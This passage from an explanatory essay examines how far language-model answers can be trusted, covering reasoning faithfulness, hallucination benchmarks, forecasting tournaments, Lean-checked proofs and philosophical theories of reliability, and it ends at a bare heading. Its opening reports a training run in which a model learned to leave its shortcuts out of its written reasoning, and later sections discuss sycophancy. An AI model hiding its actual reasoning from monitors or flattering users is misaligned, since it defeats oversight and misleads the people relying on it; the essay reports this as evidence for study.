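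Training can also weaken the connection. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Reading only the model's reasoning would therefore have misled people about how many shortcuts it took. The training penalised openness about shortcuts, so it favoured leaving them out of the text as well as avoiding them. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. One accidental training run can't show how often this happens in other systems, but it shows that reasoning can become less informative while appearing to improve.

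Counting the shortcuts a model uses but doesn't mention requires a way to detect them other than reading its written reasoning, and users usually don't have one. Researchers can change a written step and see whether the answer changes. But an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignores its written reasoning, because it may have detected that the new step was false.

### Why honesty isn't enough

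For simple facts, the evidence contradicts the testable part of the "bullshit" charge. Models have internal signals that differ between true and false statements, and wording alone doesn't explain the difference. Some of these signals also influence the models' output. This evidence doesn't settle whether models care about truth.

Such signals could help researchers measure honesty. If a model asserts that Paris is in Australia while its internal signal for that claim is strongly "false", researchers have reason to suspect dishonesty. This check would be especially useful when a model has an incentive to mislead, but the results on flattery show that a probe trained on ordinary facts can fail in those cases.

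A model's truthfulness also depends on whether its internal beliefs are accurate. Researchers usually train probes with labels from reference works, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that these labels may not match what a model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no basis for representing it as false. A model may also have learned something false. If its internal beliefs are right 90 per cent of the time and it always reports them honestly, one statement in ten will still be false.

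The "neither" signal may be the most useful for reducing errors, if it also works for real names. A developer could use it to make a model decline to answer when it has no information, which would prevent many guesses about strangers' birthdays. It wouldn't catch a wrong date that the model learned from an inaccurate web page, because the model would represent that date as true.

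## The record of systems in use: factual questions, forecasts and checked proofs

People who use a commercial model can check its answers, even though they can't read its activations. Large records now show how models do on factual questions, which mostly test recall, on forecasts, which test induction, and on mathematical proofs, which test deduction. The best current systems do well on all three, but a mistake is much easier to catch in a formal proof than in a biography.

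### Factual questions

The company Artificial Analysis tests how many facts a model can recall and whether it declines to answer when it can't. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. At the time, no model got more than 39 per cent right.

They also reported a *hallucination rate*, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate was 64 per cent for Grok 4 and 81 per cent for GPT-5. So when GPT-5 didn't give the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining to answer or answering partially.

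The leading models now answer far more factual questions correctly. The current version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, v1.1, leaves out questions that had become too easy, yet Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79 per cent right at its highest setting. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it must get about 12 per cent wrong and decline or only partly answer the other 9 per cent. Its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it did not get right that it answered wrongly, is then about 12/21, or 57 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4 per cent.

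A low hallucination rate is easy to misread. The table compares Fable 5.2 with an imaginary model that knows much less but rarely guesses. The first three columns of numbers are out of 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Share of right-or-wrong answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |
| Imaginary cautious model | 20 | 3 | 77 | 4% | 13% |

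A full answer from either model is equally likely to be wrong, even though the hallucination rate makes the cautious model look 14 times as reliable. The rate describes only what a model does when it lacks the answer, not how often that happens. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the list in June 2026, at 1 per cent. As its name suggests, this model has only about a billion parameters, so it can't have stored many of the facts and presumably declined nearly every question.

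The net score reflects both knowledge and caution, but it also depends on a judgement about how bad errors are. A wrong answer loses one point, so by the formula that Kalai and colleagues used, a model raises its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50 per cent sure. Someone looking up the dose of a medicine would want the model to be much surer than that. If a wrong answer lost nine points, the same answers from Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, although the model might have declined more often if the prompt had stated the penalty.

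Developers could inflate these scores by training on the questions that Artificial Analysis has published. That doesn't seem to have happened, because across 86 models the average net score on published questions was within 0.2 points of the average on unpublished ones. A bigger limitation is that the test measures recall, while many people now use models that search the web before answering. Searching can prevent some of these errors, but it adds others, such as relying on an inaccurate page.

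### Which weaknesses have faded

Many well-known examples of AI mistakes are out of date. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend and estimated how much of the original effect remained at the end of September 2026. They called a finding expired if no more than a fifth of the effect remained. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

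The findings that language models miscount letters and invent references are out of date. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews, and 55 per cent of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented a reference, though some other models still do. This fits Kalai and Vempala's argument that invented references were never statistically inevitable. Models still hallucinate about specialised subjects, though less than before, as one would expect if errors are mostly about facts that rarely appear in the training text.

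Invented references still reach print in large numbers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million research papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of the references in 2025 papers were to works that don't exist. The share for 2025 must be higher than about one in 755, because the 111 million include references from earlier years. Journals and preprint servers caught only a fraction of the invented references.

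These results are compatible with Queen and Zou's. Most of the papers from 2025 were written with older models, and many researchers use cheaper models than the ones that do best in tests. Even a model that rarely invents references produces many false ones when millions of people use it.

Lawyers have the same problem. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations to cases that don't exist. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the count at 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90 per cent of them from that year. By spring 2026 Charlotin had identified 1,352 cases. The software company Vaquill gives a count of 2,184 for 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

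The count has tripled in less than ten months, but that doesn't show that models invent more cases than they used to. More lawyers use AI, judges have learned to look for fake citations, and a decision may come months after the filing. The list can't provide an error rate, because it misses fakes that no court noticed and nobody counts the filings in which every citation supplied by AI was real. The list is better evidence about lawyers than about models, since lawyers could have looked up every one of these citations before filing.

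The evidence on flattery is mixed. Queen and Zou found that models now rarely abandon a correct answer because a user challenges it. Six of the eleven findings they tested on sycophancy and deception no longer held, but three grew stronger, including the finding that a model's praise follows the user's preference. Schwardmann (2026) reports in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that leading models are not becoming more sycophantic. The two studies measured different behaviour, so both may be right. Flattery is less likely to distort the answer to a factual question than it was in 2024, but it may be more likely to distort a model's opinion of a user's own essay.

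Schwardmann's experiment also suggests that a biased adviser can still be useful. Its 1,500 participants made decisions with advice from a model that tended to give them reasons for what they were already inclined to do. On average, the advice still moved them away from their initial leanings, apparently because it was informative enough to outweigh the sycophancy. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this effect.

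Published research lags behind these changes. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 publications that compared language models. The median model was 474 days old when the results appeared, and 69 per cent of the publications from 2026 tested models that were at least a year old. Most of Queen and Zou's findings had expired or weakened substantially within 15 months of publication, so an error rate in a journal article may describe a system that few people still use.

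### Forecasts

Forecasting is a cleaner test of induction than a quiz, because a model can't recall the answer to a question about the future. When Metaculus, a forecasting website, asked how many cars Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, no training text contained the number.

A single forecast is hard to judge, because a forecaster who gives rain a 70 per cent chance isn't necessarily wrong if it stays dry. A long record is hard to judge too. As Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), someone who is always right about whether the sun will rise tomorrow hasn't shown any skill. Forecasting tournaments deal with this by asking everyone the same questions and comparing the results.

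Metaculus runs tournaments for bots that forecast using language models, and has a team of ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. It compares the two sides by the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. On yes-or-no questions, a side's lead in points is 100 times the average difference between the natural logarithms of those probabilities. In spring 2025 the professionals led a team of the best bots by 20 points. They would have the same lead if they gave every actual outcome a probability of 61 per cent and the bots gave it 50 per cent.

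The gap has since nearly closed. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points, which Ben Wilson calls a statistical tie in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). In the example, a lead of that size would mean 50.1 per cent against 50. In September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, for the first time, and another came second (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026).

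The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from comparing AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. However, when a question comes with a current market price, a system can do well by staying close to that price, which would mean that it is using other people's judgement more than its own.

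The tournament bots also differ from the chatbots most people use. The spring 2026 round had 173 bots, and the professionals competed against the best ten. Successful builders often combine several forecasts for each question and revise their prompts after studying earlier mistakes. Someone who asks a chatbot once about next year's house prices should expect a worse forecast.

Hume's problem of induction also remains. The Metaculus record covers events over a few months at a time, and a forecaster who relies on how often similar things have happened will do well as long as the world keeps behaving in similar ways. The professionals depend on the same assumption, so the tie doesn't show that machines are free of the limits of induction. It does show that "it is all statistics" is no objection to a forecast, because good human forecasters also start from how often similar things have happened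 and adjust for the news.

### How a proof checker works

A proof checker such as Lean works with statements in a formal language, where every symbol has one meaning. A formal proof includes every step, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows by a fixed rule. The kernel uses no knowledge of the subject, so it checks a proof about prime numbers the same way as a proof about fluids.

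In Lean, a proof of "if P then Q" is a function f that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Given a proof p of P, f(p) is a proof of Q, and the kernel accepts this step, which is modus ponens. Inferring P from f and a proof q of Q is the mistake Haack called modus morons. f accepts only proofs of P and produces only proofs of Q, so it can't turn q into a proof of P. The kernel rejects f(q), however persuasive the accompanying English explanation is.

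Proof checking makes it possible to get deductively certain results from a system that learned by induction. Suppose each of a model's attempts at a theorem has a one in a thousand chance of being valid, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 5,000 attempts is valid is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3 per cent. The proof checker's kernel rejects all the invalid ones. The model's low success rate lengthens the search but doesn't affect whether an accepted proof is valid.

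Filtering thousands of attempts at a proof works only if the filter rejects nearly all the invalid ones. Suppose a reviewer, human or machine, recognised every valid proof but also accepted 1 per cent of the invalid ones. If about 5 of 5,000 attempts were valid, the reviewer would accept those 5 and about 50 invalid ones, so roughly ten out of eleven accepted proofs would be wrong. That error rate is acceptable for checking a careful mathematician's work, but not for filtering thousands of bad guesses.

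Tsoukalas and colleagues built a system in which language models propose ways to prove a theorem and Lean verifies each step. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) reports that the system solved nine open problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The system still depends heavily on the model, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length and nobody could find a long one by trying random symbols. Training on examples makes valid proofs common enough among the model's guesses for the search to finish.

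### Famous problems

One of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems asks whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that solutions can "blow up", with the fluid reaching infinite speed, when a smooth outside force acts on it. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). Scientific American notes that OpenAI certified the proof in Lean, which all but guarantees that it is correct.

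In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof, produced with heavy use of AI, that blow-up can occur without an outside force. With Matei Coiculescu they also proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Both proofs have computer-checkable versions, as Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up its approach after learning of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies this. The dispute affects how much credit the AI deserves for the idea but not whether either theorem is true.

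The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, and if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to any given size is always close to its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof came with a four-page note but no paper. The proof itself was 17 million lines of Lean code.

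No person could read that much code with enough care. Even a very careful author who made only one mistake per million lines would make about 17 in a proof of that length, and any of them could invalidate the proof. A program can apply the same rules to every line, so a longer proof only takes more computing time.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. In the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they describe four checks:

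- Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same file containing the raw proof.
- Two independent tools compared the theorem he had proved with Mathlib's statement and found that they were the same.
- Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof.

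Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them. Two come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. All the checkers ran on an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't have interfered.

The result is only partly evidence of what a model can do alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The checks establish that the theorem is true, but they don't show who had which idea.

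People can also check an AI's proof by reading it. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (October 2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had used for years. One concerned deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and the assumption was that no method could lower the exponent below 2. The new method lowers it to 1.9992. For a million numbers, that saves about 1 per cent of the steps, ignoring constant factors, so the result's importance is theoretical.

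An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two authors then simplified and strengthened it, as Vassilevska Williams explains in a note on the write-up. They could hardly have done so without understanding it. Readers of their paper can follow the argument, whereas the Riemann proof is code that mathematicians still have to explain.

People had believed the old assumption on inductive grounds. Many researchers had looked for a faster method and failed, so they concluded that there wasn't one. An inductively trained machine has now found a deduction that shows that conclusion was wrong.

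### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A proof checker can establish that a proof is valid, but not that it proves the intended theorem. In *Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Logan (April 2025) announced a project that "compiles fully" and has no unproved gaps. Mathematicians still treated the hypothesis as open until November 2026. In general, a file can compile without proving the theorem in its title, because its author may have added an axiom or defined a term in a way that makes the theorem easy.

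A tool called Comparator addresses both risks. According to the Spanish news site Vozpópuli, it checks that a theorem matches a specification people have reviewed and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. People still have to make sure the specification is correct.

It is easy to make an honest mistake when writing a formal statement. The Riemann hypothesis excludes the zeta function's trivial zeros, which are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If someone forgot to exclude them, the formal statement would be false, and Lean would accept a short proof that "the Riemann hypothesis" is false. Lean's conventions can also surprise newcomers. Lean defines 1/0 as 0 so that division always gives a result. "No number has a reciprocal equal to zero" is therefore true in ordinary arithmetic but false in Lean.

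Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis avoids these traps. In words, the statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. A number theorist can read it in a minute, and it was in the library before Alpöge's proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Reviewing one sentence is far less work than reviewing 17 million lines, though the definitions it uses need reviewing too.

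The Navier–Stokes results show that two correct statements can be confused. "The equations can blow up" describes both OpenAI's theorem and Buckmaster and Alpöge's, but only OpenAI's allows an outside force. The official prize problem permits such a force, so OpenAI's theorem answers it. Someone who wanted to know whether a fluid could blow up without an outside force would have needed Buckmaster and Alpöge's theorem, and no proof checker could have shown which theorem answered their question.

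Most questions have no formal statement. A proof checker such as Lean could verify that if the civil register is accurate and lists a woman's birthday as 12 October, then that is her birthday. But the proof would be trivial, and whether the register is accurate is a factual question that Lean can't settle.

### Calculations without a checker

Much scientific work consists of deduction that nobody writes in a formal language. Chandra and colleagues tested models on such work in *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), using 50 unpublished calculations from research in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of under 3 dollars each.

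Because the problems were unpublished, the model can't have recalled their solutions, though it may have recalled solutions to similar problems, as a physicist would. It is hard to see how a system that only looked up which words occur together could get 49 of the test problems right, so the result is strong evidence against the computation claim, at least for well-defined problems. It is weaker evidence about the individual steps, since only final answers were marked.

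The researchers first marked several of the model's answers wrong, then found that those answers were right and the errors were in the human-written answer key. Any test without a formal checker can have this problem. Once a model is about as accurate as the people who write the answers, a disagreement no longer shows which of them is wrong.

With only 50 problems, the true success rate on problems of this kind could be anywhere from about 89 to nearly 100 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Small error rates also compound. If a project needs 20 calculations in a row, and each has a 98 per cent chance of being right independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98²⁰, or 67 per cent. The Riemann proof has many more steps, but errors don't accumulate in the same way because the checkers tested every step.

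Physicists can partially check an answer by seeing whether the units match, whether the formula gives the known answer in a simple case, or whether a second method agrees. These checks catch many errors, but an answer can pass all of them and still be wrong by a factor of two.

### Attempts that nobody counts

A formal proof is equally valid whether a model finds it on the first attempt or the millionth. But reports of famous proofs cover only successes, so they are a poor guide to how often a model will succeed. OpenAI's 10,000 agents solved one problem, but it is unknown how many other problems such efforts failed to solve. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore doesn't imply that the same model will usually prove the next theorem it is given.

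Tests with a fixed list of questions avoid that selection but differ from daily use in other ways. Their questions are clear and have one agreed answer, while people often ask vague questions, make false assumptions or want advice that nobody could mark as simply right or wrong. The top scores also come from expensive settings. Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent at maximum effort, but someone using a free chatbot will usually get a weaker model that spends less time on the question.

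Companies do sometimes publish failures. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, three months before Alpöge's proof. The attempt failed, but Claude improved a long-standing result about the fraction of zeros that lie on the critical line. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the work, and Anthropic produced a Lean version that passes Comparator. Anthropic disclosed the failure when it announced this result. An attempt that produced nothing would have had no such announcement, so outsiders can't work out what share of open problems current models can solve.

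## From the evidence to trust in a single answer

Test scores describe thousands of answers, but a person who asks a model a question must decide whether to believe a single answer. Philosophers studied a version of this problem long before language models existed, because people's beliefs also come from processes that are usually right and sometimes wrong.

### Reliable processes

Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that produces mostly true beliefs. On this theory, known as reliabilism, good eyesight and careful reasoning justify beliefs, while guesswork and wishful thinking don't. Goldman didn't specify exactly how reliable a process has to be, though it must be right much more than half the time.

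The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) illustrates the theory with Arthur, who has good reason to believe two things from which a third follows, but believes the third only because he would like it to be true. His belief is unjustified because he didn't use the proof available to him. A model that recalls 17 × 24 = 408 and then adds a derivation it never used is like Arthur, because its answer is only as reliable as its recall. But a user who follows the derivation and finds every step valid has a reason to believe the answer, regardless of how the model got it.

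Laurence BonJour objected to reliabilism with the case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York. BonJour thought this belief unjustified, even though a reliable process produced it. Reliabilists have several replies, but a person who believes a new chatbot without knowing anything about its record is in much the same position as Norman, even if the chatbot is excellent. A user needs some evidence that the process behind an answer is reliable before they can reasonably trust the answer.

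### Which record counts

That evidence has to concern the right process, and any process fits many descriptions. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, imagine Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. The process behind her belief can be described as vision, as identifying trees, or as judging a species by the shape of its leaves, and each of these has a different success rate. Calling it "a quick glance" doesn't help, because a glance is enough to see that there is a tree in the yard but not to count its leaves. They judged the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

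Probability has the same difficulty, which philosophers call the reference-class problem. Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the probability of an event can change depending on how we classify it. He argues that this is a problem for several interpretations of probability, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief.

Suppose a model gets 9,500 out of 10,000 test questions right. A thousand of the questions are about little-known people, and the model gets 600 of those right. It gets 8,900 of the other 9,000 right. Someone who asks it about a little-known person should start from a 60 per cent chance that the answer is right. The overall figure of 95 per cent is correct, but it mostly reflects other kinds of questions.

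The user could narrow the class further, for instance to questions about little-known Portuguese engineers. But if the test included only 25 such questions and the model got 15 right, its true success rate for the class could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent. The narrowest class contains only the user's own question, so the model's success rate is either 0 or 100 per cent, and the user is still trying to find out which it is.

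Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, distinguish the problem of finding the probability for a single case from that of making many predictions at once. They argue that statistical tools can't solve the first problem but can efficiently reduce the second. For example, a developer with a million marked answers could compare a model's confidence with its accuracy in thousands of overlapping groups and correct the confidence wherever the two differ. This would make the confidence figures more accurate across those groups, but it still wouldn't give the one true probability for a particular question.

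In practice, a user can choose the narrowest class that has enough test results and differs from other classes in a way that affects accuracy. Accuracy depends on how often people have written the fact down, how many steps a calculation takes, and whether a question looks like a famous riddle with one detail changed. The date of the tests also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions the objection that a process can be more reliable at one time than another, as weather forecasting has been, and language models improve much faster than weather forecasting has.

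### Whether the answer would have changed

Robert Nozick's tracking condition tests whether a belief would have been different if the facts had been different. Baumann (2008) explains in *Is Knowledge Safe?* that its two parts concern only situations close to the actual one. The first, *sensitivity*, is that the person would not believe the claim if it were false. Becker and Black describe the idea behind it as a capacity to distinguish the situation where the belief is true from others.

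Suppose a model's training text ends in January, and in December a user asks it who the mayor of a small town is. The model names the person who was mayor in January and still is. Few mayors leave office in a given year, so this way of answering is reliable. But the model would have given the same name if the mayor had resigned in June, so its answer is reliable without being sensitive. If it had first checked the town's website, and the site was up to date, its answer would have been both reliable and sensitive.

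A model can also fail the second condition, that the person would still believe the claim in similar situations where it is true. If it answers "Who is the mayor?" correctly but gives a different name for "Who's the mayor at the moment?", its first answer was partly luck, because a trivial change in wording led to an error even though the mayor was the same. Users can test this by rewording the question.

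Nozick applied his condition to the method a person used to form a belief, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* explains. His best-known example is a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, her family would tell her he was well to spare her worry, and she would believe them. She still knows he is well, because she is looking at him, and by looking she would have noticed an illness. The method matters for chatbots too, because the same product may answer one question from memory and the next by searching the web, in the same confident style, so the user needs to know which method it used.

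Sensitivity is too strict a requirement for reasonable belief. The user who accepts the mayor's name from memory, knowing that mayors seldom change, is reasonable. Sensitivity is more useful for identifying which errors a given method could not have avoided.

### Testimony or instrument

People usually learn facts like a mayor's name by taking someone else's word for them. Sanford Goldberg argues that whether a listener's belief is justified depends on how well the speaker formed the same belief. If the speaker's belief falls just short of being justified, so does the listener's, even if the listener did nothing wrong. If a model's answer counts as testimony, whether a user is justified in believing it depends in the same way on the process that produced it.

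There are good reasons to count a model's answer as testimony. Its content comes largely from people who vouched for what they wrote, and a user can ask follow-up questions, as with a human witness. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) adds that an answer such as "The meeting is at 3 PM" works as an assertion whether or not the model has beliefs, because it is presented as knowledge and leads the user to rely on it. DeVilling therefore judges such answers by the standards for human assertions.

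The argument against trusting a single answer is that nobody vouches for it. Reynolds points out that testimony normally involves a speaker who takes responsibility for a claim and a hearer who trusts the speaker to do so. On this view, a language model learns from people's testimony but doesn't have the standing to testify itself. A biographer may have checked a date carefully, but didn't assure the user that the model had copied it correctly.

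The alternative is to treat the answer like an instrument reading. The philosopher David Armstrong compared a reliable belief to a thermometer. People trust thermometers because someone has tested them, without expecting them to take responsibility. This approach suits models, since most of what we know about them comes from tests. But a thermometer measures only one quantity, so testing it at several temperatures shows how it will behave at others. A model answers questions on subjects as different as contract law and cooking, and a good score on one subject is weak evidence about another.

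A good thermometer also gives nearly the same reading each time at the same temperature. In Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, Mesut Cicek reports that free versions of ChatGPT from 2024 and 2025 could give different answers when a question was repeated. Stronger models may be more consistent. A user who repeats a question and gets conflicting answers learns that at least one is wrong. Matching answers are less informative, because a model can repeat the same error, just as a badly adjusted thermometer can be wrong by the same amount every time.

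Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that chatbots pose a new difficulty compared with more familiar sources, which people know how to judge. Careless spelling on a website, for instance, is a reason to doubt its facts, but a model spells just as well when its answer is wrong.

For an answer with no sources, the comparison with an instrument is more useful, because it points the user to the model's test results on similar questions. When a model links to a document and the user reads it, the document is the testimony and the model has served as a library catalogue. The user can then judge the document's author as they would any other author.

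### Inherited and live correction

Reading the document also gives the user a chance to discover that the model was wrong. Reynolds builds a theory around such chances and applies it to the whole "arrangement", which includes the model, the prompt, and any documents, tools, checkers or human reviewers that can still affect the answer. An arrangement has *corrective control* over a subject if it can detect and repair a new error about that subject.

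Text contains the results of much past correction. People have measured the boiling points of common liquids many times and replaced bad figures with better ones, and a model trained on their writing benefits from this. Reynolds calls such inherited support "derivative answerability". This support depends on why people made the earlier corrections. Propagandists also revise their texts, but to please an audience or follow a party line, and a model trained on enough propaganda would inherit the results of those revisions.

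Inherited correction stops when training stops, even if the training used a proof checker or program tests to correct the model's errors. A model that learned arithmetic this way may add very well, but it can't use that training to tell whether a figure published this morning is right. A correction that a user makes in conversation normally lasts only for that conversation, unless the system saves it and uses it later.

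Philosophers and computer scientists have mostly debated a different question, the grounding problem, which asks whether a model's words refer to things in the world. Bender and Koller argue that they don't, using the example of an octopus that learns language only from messages on a cable. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory-deprivation chamber with only a text screen, and argue that Izzy's words do refer. Reynolds replies that the dispute doesn't settle whether errors get corrected. Suppose that Izzy's word "Paris" refers to Paris. If a bridge in Paris collapses and nobody types this on the screen, Izzy will go on believing that the bridge is standing. A system can therefore refer to things in the world and still have no way to find out that it is wrong about them.

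Corrective control requires five things, which we can illustrate with the mayor who resigns in June:

- *Target access*: the resignation has to reach the system, for example through an up-to-date town website.
- *Detectability*: the system has to be able to register that the website and its draft answer disagree.
- *Independence*: the website must not simply repeat the draft's mistake, as it would if both came from the same old list.
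- *Attribution*: the disagreement has to be specific enough to show what needs changing.
- *Effective uptake*: the system has to be able to change the name in time.

All five conditions have to work together along one path. Reynolds gives the example of a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly warns when the thermometer drifts. If everyone ignores the warnings, the first four conditions hold but nothing gets corrected.

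This theory predicts that a tool will help only where it supplies a kind of check the model lacked. Retrieval should help with questions that a record can answer, such as who is mayor, but it can fail on these if the index is out of date or the search returns only half of the relevant passage. It should do little for a question that needs a new measurement. Running code should help most when the model uses the result to revise its program. Self-consistency, in which a model produces several answers and keeps the most common one, should make its answers more coherent but can't add a fact that none of them contains. Image input should help a model name an object, but shouldn't by itself give it an accurate measurement.

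Reynolds proposes a medical experiment to test this. One group of questions would be about what published guidelines recommend, and the other would depend on a patient's current measurements. Retrieval should help mainly with the first group and a measuring tool mainly with the second. If retrieval alone helped equally with both, that would count against the theory. A second experiment would compare two checkers that are equally accurate overall, one built from the same family of models as the system it checks and one trained separately. The checker that shares fewer of the system's errors should correct more of them.

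As of August 2026, Reynolds had not run these designs on real systems. The paper includes simulations to test the method of analysis. In one, the theory's distinctions produced the results, but measurement noise made those distinctions useless for prediction. Reynolds concedes that a simpler theory, that systems do better with more relevant information, makes the same prediction about the medical questions. To improve on it, the new theory would have to predict the effects of untried combinations of tools and tasks more accurately.

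Some existing results bear indirectly on the predictions. Reynolds cites a 2021 study in which retrieval reduced hallucination in conversation, which supports the claim about records but doesn't test the claim about measurement. An experiment by Kalai and colleagues is harder for the theory to explain. They had models answer factual questions twice and decline if the answers disagreed. This reduced errors even though the missing support was a record. The likely reason is that a model without the record gives a different answer each time. Comparing the answers can reveal that the record is missing, though it can't supply the fact.

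### What a check is worth

The independence condition has the largest effect on how much a user should trust a checked answer. Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time on questions like the user's, and a separate check passes 95 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the check passes 760 of the 800 right ones and 20 of the 200 wrong ones, so the probability that a passed answer is right is 760/780, or about 97.4 per cent.

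Now suppose that the check tends to make the same mistakes as the model, as a second copy of the model might, and passes 70 per cent of the wrong answers. It still passes 760 right answers, but also 140 wrong ones. The probability that a passed answer is right is 760/900, or 0.844, which is hardly higher than with no check.

The same calculation is shorter with odds. The odds that an answer is right start at 4 to 1. A pass multiplies them by the share of right answers that pass divided by the share of wrong answers that pass. For the independent check, this ratio is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5, which gives odds of 38 to 1. For the other check, it is 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, which gives odds of about 5.4 to 1.

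A second check changes the odds only if it adds new information. If the answer also passed a check with the same pass rates, whose mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, the odds would rise to 361 to 1, or a probability of 0.997. Repeating the first check and getting the same verdict for the same reason would leave the odds at 38 to 1.

The probability that an answer is right after it passes a check also depends on how likely it was to be right beforehand. If the question is about a little-known person and the model is right only 60 per cent of the time on such questions, passing the independent check raises the probability to 0.934, while passing the check with shared blind spots raises it to only 0.671. A user who started from the model's overall score would be overconfident in both cases.

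A failed check is also informative. In the original example, the independent check rejects 40 right answers and 180 wrong ones, so a rejected answer has only an 18 per cent chance of being right. With shared blind spots, the check rejects 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so the chance is 40 per cent.

The hard part is finding out how many wrong answers a check passes. Testers have to measure this on mistakes the model really makes, because a checker may easily catch planted errors and still accept ones it would have made itself. Overall accuracy can hide the problem, since a checker that passed every answer would be right 80 per cent of the time in this example but would add no information.

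Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, is an extreme case. Roxanne has no evidence that her car's fuel gauge works. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and then notes that the gauge was right. After many such successes she decides that it is reliable. But she only compared the gauge with itself, so her method could never have shown that it was unreliable. Someone who asks a model a question, asks it whether the answer is correct, and counts every yes as a success is doing nearly the same thing. Unlike the gauge, the model may sometimes catch a slip on a second reading, but it will rarely catch a mistake that it has learned.

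### Confidence in the wording

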